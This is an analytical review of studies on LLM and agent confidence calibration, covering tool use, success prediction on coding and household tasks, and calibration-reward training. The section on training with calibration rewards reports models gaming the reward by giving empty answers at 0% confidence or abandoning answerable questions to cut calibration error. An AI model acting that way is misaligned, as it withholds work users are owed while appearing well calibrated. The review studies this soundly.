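Mean confidence on shared mistakes excludes correct answers, so it can rise while overconfidence falls. Suppose a model without tools answers 15 of 100 questions correctly and states 88% confidence in every answer. Its overconfidence is 88 − 15 = 73 points. With search, it answers 43 correctly and states 95% confidence in every answer, so its overconfidence is 95 − 43 = 52 points. Its confidence in wrong answers has risen by 7 points, while its overconfidence has fallen by 21.

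These numbers are close to the real ones for Natural Questions. The table below estimates overconfidence in the pilot study as confidence minus accuracy, assuming the model was as confident in its other answers as in the shared mistakes. For the trained versions, the estimates are within about three points of the ECE the paper reports elsewhere. The estimates for the other two conditions can't be checked this way.

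| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 72 | 56 | 52 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 85 | 87 | 69 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 81 | 85 | 68 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 34 | 43 | 12 |

By this estimate, search greatly reduced overconfidence on Natural Questions and hardly changed it on HotpotQA. Prompting the model to use code made it more overconfident on all three sets of problems, because its accuracy fell more than its confidence did. Accuracy presumably fell because a model this small is bad at solving problems through code without training. Only the trained version was less overconfident with code than without tools.

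Even then, its confidence was far above its accuracy. On AIME 2024, its ECE was 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the trained search version on Natural Questions. Its AUROC on AIME was 0.49, so its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On the much easier MATH-500 problems, its ECE was 0.15, so the difficulty of the problems evidently mattered more than the type of tool.

The design also has three weaknesses as a comparison of tools. First, search was used only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the difference could come from the subject rather than the tool. Second, the trained versions differ from the original model in both training and tool access, and no version had similar training without a tool. On Natural Questions, about two thirds of the rise in confidence appeared only after training. Third, the model without tools was already 97% confident in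 its wrong mathematical answers. Confidence had almost no room to rise, so erratic confidence scores alone could have lowered the average.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* also compares two sources for the same type of tool, search. The trained search version answered short factual questions from SimpleQA-verified using either a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or live web search. Its accuracy was 35% and its ECE 0.61 with Wikipedia, compared with 76% and 0.21 with the web, which the researchers describe as the noisier source. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with the web. The web would then have lowered the calibration error by making the model right more often, while its confidence stayed about the same.

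### Larger models and a fixed collection of documents

*The Confidence Dichotomy* cites earlier benchmarks on which agents with web search had higher calibration errors than models without tools. Results from the live web are hard to interpret because pages change and companies do not disclose how their search engines rank pages. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues removed this problem by giving every agent the same collection of 100,195 documents. Their 830 questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark whose answers are short but very hard to find. For one question, the agent must find the title of a research publication from clues about its subject and the careers of two of its three authors. Student annotators checked that the collection contains enough evidence to answer each question, and the researchers added many distracting documents.

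Each model answered without search, with BM25 (a standard keyword method), and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (which matches documents by meaning). Each cell gives accuracy, then RMS calibration error, both in percent.

| Model | No search | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 / 25 | 56 / 14 | 70 / 9 |
| o3 | 20 / 14 | 49 / 13 | 63 / 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3 / 49 | 29 / 46 | 43 / 40 |
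| Sonnet 4 | 2 / 41 | 14 / 30 | 37 / 25 |
| Opus 4 | 2 / 12 | 16 / 22 | 36 / 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 / 74 | 15 / 69 | 35 / 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 / 79 | 16 / 29 | 33 / 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 / 77 | 19 / 52 | 29 / 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 / 68 | 3 / 57 | 10 / 60 |

With the better search method, seven of the nine models had a lower calibration error than with no search. Their confidence did not all change in the same direction. Assuming the errors are mostly overconfidence, GPT-4.1's average confidence rose from about 78% to 90%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from about 82% to 55%. Opus 4's average confidence without search was at most about 14%. Its low confidence evidently reflected its inability to answer, and search could hardly have improved its calibration.

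Extra evidence sometimes raises confidence as much as accuracy. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read whole documents instead of only their openings, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, but its calibration error stayed at about 54 to 55.

The calibration figures for o3 are doubtful. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) regraded the released answers with a different judge model. Accuracy for o3 was nearly the same, but its calibration errors with the two search methods were 39 and 33 instead of the original 13 and 17. For GPT-5, the calibration errors were within a point of the originals. Grading can't explain so large a difference for o3 when accuracy barely changed, so the two teams may have read its stated confidence differently.

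Hsu and colleagues also tested newer models with a better-configured keyword search, which returned many more documents and let the agent choose which to read. GPT-5's calibration error fell to 7 with this search, and the newer models had errors between 6 and 17. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 83%, and an error of 16. A model with that accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have an error of 17, so GPT-5.5 may have been almost certain of every answer.

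Errors are large again on harder questions. For *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 544 questions from links between obscure Wikipedia entries and kept only those that a search agent did not answer reliably.

| Model with search | BrowseComp-Plus: accuracy / error | LoHoSearch: accuracy / error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 / 16 | 35 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 / 7 | 16 / 35 |
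| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 / 10 | 10 / 35 |

The models could search in both tests, so access to search can't by itself explain why the errors in one were three to five times as large as in the other. The tests do differ in their search systems and prompts, and the LoHoSearch errors are less exact because some models left out their confidence. A model that was uncertain and stated low confidence would have had a low error on these questions, although Zhao and colleagues interpret the high errors as a sign that the models were uncertain.

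### Overconfident agents that still rank their answers well

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, which researched BrowseComp questions on the live web and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each final answer. Both were badly overconfident. When the better model stated 90% to 94% confidence, it was right only 53% of the time. Higher confidence still went with higher accuracy, since almost no answer with confidence below 70% was right, while answers above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer.

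An invented set of 100 answers shows how both can be true:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 85% | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| 50% | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Average confidence is 79% and accuracy is 30%, so the agent is overconfident by 49 points. But its AUROC is 0.86, because most right answers are in the top confidence group and most wrong ones are below it. Keeping only the answers given at 97% confidence would raise accuracy from 30% to 65%, and discarding those at 50% would remove no correct answers.

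*BrowseConf* uses this kind of ranking to decide when an agent should try again. The researchers used a separate set of questions to find the lowest confidence threshold above which answers were more accurate than average by a chosen margin. Because the threshold is based on measured accuracy, the agent's stated confidence does not have to be calibrated. On the test questions, the agent started again whenever its confidence fell below the threshold, up to ten attempts in all. If no attempt reached the threshold, the agent gave its most confident answer.

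For gpt-oss-120b, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 34% to 52%, using 3.8 attempts per question on average. Taking the most common of ten answers gave 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 29.5% to 41%, compared with 37% for the most common answer. But on the Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly better with the most common answer, which took more attempts.

The prompt may have made confidence look more informative than it would be in ordinary use. The 2025 preprint of *BrowseConf* shows that the prompt told the models to assume every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find one. An agent that found nothing therefore had to guess, and it could indicate this only by reporting low confidence. It is easier for an agent to recognize that its search found nothing than that a plausible answer is wrong.

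Other results suggest that the ranking is useful more widely. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with search on BrowseComp, its Chinese version and text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models' final confidence averaged 65%, but only about 31% of attempts succeeded. The mean AUROC was still 0.85.

A model could get a high AUROC over many questions just by recognizing the easy ones, so choosing among several answers to the same question is a stricter test. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each LoHoSearch question 16 times. A single attempt was right about 9% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right for 38% of the questions. Picking the answer with the highest confidence was right 25% of the time, better than voting, although the model's calibration error on this benchmark was 48. Its confidence therefore contained information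 about the particular answer as well as the question.

### Science questions with and without tools

No 2026 study appears to have compared confidence on the same science questions with and without tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* comes closest because it made this comparison on mathematics problems, but only for one small model with code. Li and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam and found that the AUROC of final confidence ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, but all their models could search. Comparing their results with the exam's leaderboard would not isolate the effect of search, because the models, prompts and selection of questions also differ.

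A direct test would give one model the same science questions with no tools, with search, with code and with both, and record its confidence in every answer. Science suits this design better than trivia or pure mathematics because a single problem can require both looking up a constant and calculating with it. The test could then vary the type of tool while keeping the subject the same.

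## Can an agent tell whether a long task will succeed?

On a long task, such as repairing a program, the most useful confidence estimate is the probability that the whole task will succeed, preferably given before the agent has spent time and money on it. Agents usually put this probability far too high, and their estimates are only weakly related to whether a run succeeds. Separate predictors trained on recorded runs do better, although part of their gain comes from learning how often the agent succeeds overall.

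Researchers call the full sequence of an agent's steps and tool results on one task a trajectory. Four datasets supply many of the trajectories:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** 500 tasks in which an agent changes the code of a software project to fix a reported problem.
- **GAIA:** tasks for a general assistant, which often require planning, several tools, and real documents and websites.
- **ALFWorld:** household chores in a simulated home, which the agent carries out through text commands.
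- **WebShop:** shopping tasks on a simulated website, where the agent looks for a product that fits a request.

### Why confidence in single steps does not add up

Suppose a task takes ten steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. If the errors all fall in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, it succeeds only 50% of the time. An agent that states 95% confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated on the steps in all three cases.

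For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the chance that both succeed as

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. For a step with success rate p, s² is p(1 − p). With both rates at 0.95, the chance that both succeed is 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ, which rises from about 90% for independent steps to 95% when the steps always succeed or fail together. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. When all the errors fall in the same runs, that chance is 0.95 for the first step and 1 for the other nine.

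Errors do seem to cluster in practice. The same paper tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, where a built-in planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. A step counted as right if it did not take the agent farther away. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs would get through them without a wrong step, but 62% did.

Although clustering makes the product too low, overconfidence in the steps makes it too high. If a model states 95% confidence in steps that are right 80% of the time, it is 15 points too confident in each. Over four independent steps, the product of its confidences is 81% and the true chance of success is 41%, a gap of 40 points. The paper's chains of four unrelated questions showed a similar increase, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains where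 errors were correlated, overconfidence in single answers mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

Agents can also repair mistakes, so one wrong step does not always ruin a task. On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama 3.1 8B, and both models stated about 85% confidence in it. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 8% to 10% of all the runs with a wrong step succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the steps used for repair, since each run was limited to 50. Harder games probably also cause both more wrong steps and more failures.

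### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models for the chance that a whole task would succeed, rather than asking about individual steps. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. Its solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. One copy of a model tried to solve each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success.

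The estimate before the task came from a copy that could read the code but not run or change it. For the estimate afterward, the copy also saw the finished code change, called a patch. In a variant of this review, the copy had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate: before, after, after looking for bugs | AUROC: before, after, after looking for bugs |
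|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 73%, 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 77%, 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 61%, 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

All the average estimates were far above the success rates. Gemini's were the worst after the task, averaging 77% for patches that worked 22% of the time. Its estimates before the task were all close to 100%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

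For all three models, the estimate before the task had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary review afterward. If the difference is real, it is strange, because the reviewer has the patch as well as all the earlier information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the copy that had seen only the code gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to find. The copy that read the patch thought its logic was sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

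The evidence for a general advantage is weak, though. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterward. None of the differences was statistically significant. Their shared direction across all three models adds little evidence, because three independent tests would agree by chance a quarter of the time, and these tests were not independent, since the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

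The researchers also asked for estimates when a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its success rate. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop hardly helped to identify failures. A different prompt, which showed Claude the finished patch, produced an average of 61%. The estimates evidently depend heavily on the prompt's wording and on what the model is shown.

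Looking for bugs gave the best calibration of the three methods for every model, but it did not always make the model better at telling working patches from failed ones. GPT lowered its estimates almost equally for both, by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failed ones. This reduced its ECE, but recalibrating the ordinary reviews on known outcomes reduced it much further, to 0.01 instead of 0.30. Claude lowered its estimates by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini by 5 and 18. The larger reductions for failed patches suggest that both models found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

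### Estimates after every tool call

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) expected that an agent might judge a task better once it knew the code. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each. The agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

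All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence in the tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the rest.

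Claude's confidence rose during a task in this study and fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The studies used different Claude models and tasks of different difficulty. In this study, the agent doing the work gave the estimates, while Kaddour and colleagues told a second copy to read the record and look for signs of confusion. Either the models or the method could explain the difference, so neither a rise nor a fall is a general property of agents.

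### Do the agent's choices fit its stated chances?

A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on such estimates. Each model received nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for code that worked and cost $1 for code that didn't. The model stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. It could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

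If a model acts on its stated chance of success, it should accept a contract only when that chance is above some threshold. The researchers let the threshold vary with the money earned so far, and nearly all the decisions were consistent with such a threshold.

The threshold also shows how the model weighs losses against gains, by the same reasoning as for the tool-call threshold. A model that maximized average profit would have a threshold of 0.5. A model with a threshold of 0.8 would be giving a dollar lost four times the weight of a dollar gained. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, but the prompt told them to decline any contract they were not confident about, so they may just have been following instructions.

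Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions but did poorly because they overestimated their chances of success. That seems more favorable than the finding by Pal and colleagues that models often search, or fail to search, regardless of their confidence. But the contract prompt asked for the chance of success and the decision in the same line, which makes it easy for a model to match them, while Pal and colleagues asked in separate conversations. The threshold test is also lenient. If a model accepted 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero would fit 95% of its decisions, whatever chances it had stated.

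Some models improved with experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. Its estimates already gave some indication of which tasks it could solve, so it earned more by applying a stricter threshold. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero.

### Calibration measures for a whole trajectory

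Many agents state a confidence at each step, and there are several ways to turn these into a single confidence for the whole run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the last confidence, the average and the lowest. If an agent states 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.82 and 0.6. Using the last assumes that the agent's final view takes account of everything before it, and using the lowest assumes that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step.

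For an ordinary agent on ALFWorld, the ECE was 0.306 with the last confidence, 0.286 with the average and 0.255 with the lowest. On WebShop, all three were between 0.329 and 0.342. The small advantage of the lowest confidence does not show that weak steps predict failure, because the lowest number can never be above the other two and so will usually have a smaller error when an agent is overconfident. It also tends to fall as a run gets longer, since there are more chances for a low number.

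These measures give one number per run. Trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proposes, instead checks the estimates that an agent makes along the way. At each checkpoint, such as every step, the agent states the chance that the whole task will succeed. The measure groups all these estimates into bins and compares them with the final outcomes:

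$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average estimate}_m\,\bigr|$$

This is the ordinary ECE formula, except that nₘ and n count checkpoints instead of answers, so a run with 20 checkpoints counts 20 times.

Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs will succeed and the agent estimates a 50% chance of success at the first checkpoint of each, so it is underconfident by 10 points. Half the runs finish before the second checkpoint, and 45 of those 50 succeed. Only 15 of the 50 that continue will succeed, but the agent again estimates 50% at their second checkpoint, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Over all 150 checkpoints, the average estimate is 50% and the success rate is (60 + 15)/150, also 50%, so the TC-ECE is 0 despite the errors at both stages.

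The researchers saw this with Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching. Its TC-ECE was 0.125, but its estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all the estimates together lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at the sixth step. Only 15 runs reached that step, so the size of the error there is uncertain.

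Late overconfidence was even larger on ALFWorld, where runs are much longer. Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident by 12 points over the first ten steps and overconfident by 42 over the last ten. Llama 3.1 8B's overconfidence grew from 30 points to 83. On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than Qwen2.5-32B (72%, compared with 66%), but it was overconfident at every step and its TC-ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248.

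### A baseline that knows only the step number

An agent still working at step 40 of 50 is probably struggling to finish, and a program can detect this without reading the agent's output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* therefore compares the agent's stated confidence with the success estimates of a simple model that uses only the step number.

| Test | Stated confidence: TC-ECE, AUROC | Step number only: TC-ECE, AUROC |
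|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125, 0.591 | 0.046, 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209, 0.533 | 0.021, 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650, 0.293 | 0.009, 0.768 |

The calibration errors are not a fair comparison, because the researchers fitted the baseline to known outcomes but used the agent's stated confidence without adjustment. AUROC is fairer, and by that measure the step number ranked checkpoints clearly better than stated confidence on ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, the two were too close to separate for Qwen. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its checkpoints better than the step number, which was useless there because nearly all its runs were short. Whether stated confidence adds information therefore depends on the task and the model.

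Llama's AUROC of 0.293 suggests that the agent was more confident in runs it would fail, but pooling early and late checkpoints could also produce this result. Llama's estimates rose from roughly 60% early in a run to over 80% late, and most late checkpoints come from failing runs because successful ones have already ended. Pooling would then put the AUROC below 0.5 even if the estimates were no higher for failing runs at any given step. Comparing runs at the same step would distinguish between these explanations.

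The baseline must not use the total length of a run, because that length is unknown while the agent is working and is a strong predictor of the outcome. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that took three steps succeeded, but only 13% of those that reached the limit of six did.

A well-calibrated estimate of success would still not be enough to decide when a person should step in. Two runs might each have a 40% chance of success, but asking the user a question might raise one to 80% and the other to only 45%. The paper calls this increase, 40 points in the first run and 5 in the second, the intervention advantage, and few benchmarks measure it.

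### Predictors trained on recorded runs

A separate predictor can learn the signs of failure from past runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their method Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run, such as how they change between steps, how steady they are within a step, and how they look at the start and the end. It also uses simple facts such as the number of steps. If x is the list of features, the predicted chance of success is

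$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

The predictor learns the weights w and the constant b from runs with known outcomes. The researchers chose a simple model because they had at most 500 runs per dataset, too few to train a large network reliably. The table compares the version of the predictor that selects the most useful features with the average token probability in the agent's last step. For GPQA, the researchers removed the answer options, so the agent had to write its own answer.

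| Dataset | Last step: ECE, Brier score, AUROC | Trained predictor: ECE, Brier score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.424, 0.413, 0.614 | 0.102, 0.213, 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.686, 0.561, 0.604 | 0.031, 0.090, 0.644 |
| GAIA | 0.382, 0.375, 0.607 | 0.142, 0.233, 0.686 |

The result on Humanity's Last Exam is the most striking but probably the least useful. The scores for the last step imply that the agent was right on only about 10% of these questions, according to a flawed answer key. A predictor that always stated 10% would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the trained predictor. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning that the agent nearly always fails, and the AUROC rose by only 0.04. The AUROC gains on GPQA and GAIA were about twice as large, so the features do contain some information about whether an individual run will succeed.

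A test on new data shows the same division. The researchers trained a predictor on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked the runs as well as the predictor trained on the exam itself, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its estimates of how often the agent succeeds were much less accurate, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031.

A predictor trained on the study's seven other datasets was better calibrated on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself, with an ECE of 0.118 compared with 0.142. But its AUROC was also lower, at 0.647, so it was worse at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail. Its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give on any dataset, so it would help a user less than its low ECE suggests.

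Later work used the model's internal state to predict success, as Subramani and colleagues had done for single function calls. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three open coding models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, giving them up to ten turns to complete tasks in a command shell, a database or Python. One method averages the model's internal state at the end of each action, excluding the final submission, and trains a simple classifier to predict success from the average. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration and 0.45 to 0.70 for token probability. It beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

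The classifier's calibration error was not consistently lower, which matters little because all the methods learned from known outcomes. Internal states also reflect what a task is about, so the classifier may partly have learned which kinds of task a model fails. This is a more serious limit, because that knowledge would help less on unfamiliar work. Like MICE, the classifier also needs access to the model's internal states.

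### Training agents on final outcomes

Instead of adding a predictor, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent's own stated confidence. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each ALFWorld task six times during training and stated its chance of success at every step. Part of the reward for a step was

$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the Brier penalty, so the agent does best by stating its true chance.

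Four versions of this training lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from learning the success rate. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts took more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

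The first three steps are a better test because the step number barely predicts the outcome that early. On those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format gave 0.71. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent solved about as many tasks as before.

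Hathidara then separated an agent's ability to distinguish tasks that are hard for it from easier ones and its ability to distinguish better from worse attempts at the same task. An ordinary AUROC mixes the two. Suppose an agent always succeeds at task A and states 100% confidence, but succeeds in half its attempts at task B and always states 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.83 over equal numbers of attempts at both tasks, but 0.5 for task B alone. Its confidence could help a user decide which tasks to give it, but not which attempt at task B to accept.

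On ALFWorld, the gain was in the first ability. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterward, with no significant improvement. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could have missed a modest effect. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised the same-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but there was no gain over all the steps.

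## Does training for a lower calibration error make confidence more useful?

Training can greatly lower a model's calibration error, and in most experiments it also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a model can also lower the error by giving up on hard questions and stating 0% confidence. One search agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.610 to 0.027 while its number of right answers fell by more than a third.

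### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues criticize ordinary marking for the same flaw. In the MIT EECS news article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, Mehul Damani explains that the model therefore "learns to guess when it is unsure". The reward is also the same whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence in its guess.

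This explains why such training doesn't correct overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why confidence often rises. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the ordinary reward, and the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. Over five sets of test problems, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372. By ECE alone, its confidence had improved, but its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so its confidence had become almost useless for finding mistakes.

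### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q after its answer, and the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

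The first term of the reward is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was a perfect 0.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, to vary the model's uncertainty. The table compares ordinary training with RLCR. The model was not trained on any of the six other datasets, which include GPQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions.

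| Questions | Accuracy: ordinary, RLCR | ECE: ordinary, RLCR | AUROC: ordinary, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| Average of six other datasets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| GPQA | 39.5%, 41.5% | 0.60, 0.16 | 0.50, 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8%, 91.3% | 0.09, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.73 |

On average, RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination on unfamiliar questions without lowering accuracy. The result on GPQA's science questions is much weaker than its ECE suggests. The model became less confident in its science answers overall, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.55, close to chance, and the Brier score was 0.27, worse than the 0.243 it would have got by always stating 41.5% confidence.

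The reverse happened on CommonsenseQA. The ordinary model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, which happened to be close to its 91% accuracy on this one. RLCR made the model underconfident there, but its confidence now helped identify wrong answers, and recalibration could correct the average level.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty that RLCR also includes. Adding this analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

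Damani and colleagues also trained the model on mathematics. Its ECE on GPQA was then 0.10, compared with 0.53 after ordinary training, but its accuracy was 43.3% instead of 50.0%. GPQA is small enough that chance could explain much of the accuracy difference. In a version first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, accuracy fell to 32.6%. That model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, presumably because of its training on mathematics problems. A warning in the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy across the five datasets the model had not been trained on.

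### Search agents that gave up

RLCR and related methods train confidence in a single answer, as Hathidara points out, not in the success of a long task. *The Confidence Dichotomy*, whose pilot study compared search with code, applied RLCR to agents that search before giving such an answer. The researchers trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the collection to search. They also varied the weight λ of the penalty:

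$$R = y - \lambda (q - y)^2$$

RLCR is the case λ = 1. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − λp(1 − p), and its slope is

$$1 - \lambda(1 - 2p).$$

The slope measures how much the model gains by improving its chance of being right, p. Under the ordinary reward (λ = 0) the slope is always 1, but at λ = 1 it is 2p, which is close to zero on questions the model rarely gets right. Raising the chance from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 points under the ordinary reward, about 0.036 at λ = 1/3, and 0.0075 at λ = 1.

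The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that it was not trained on. The last two rows are explained below.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.702 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.740 |
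| Margin reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.763 |
| Ordinary reward, confidences rescaled | 34.8% | 0.583 | 0.549 | 0.702 |

At λ = 1, every score for confidence is excellent. The scores fit a simple pattern in which the agent states 100% confidence in all its right answers and a few wrong ones, and 0% in the rest. Out of 100 questions, that makes about 21 right answers and 3 wrong ones at 100%, and 76 wrong answers at 0%. The same pattern reproduces the agent's scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Ordinary training gave about 35 right answers, so the agent must have given up on some questions it could have answered.

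An invented example shows why neither ECE nor AUROC reveals this. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 80 harder ones. It can attempt them all and state these chances as its confidence, or give up on the 80 and state 0% confidence on those.

| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
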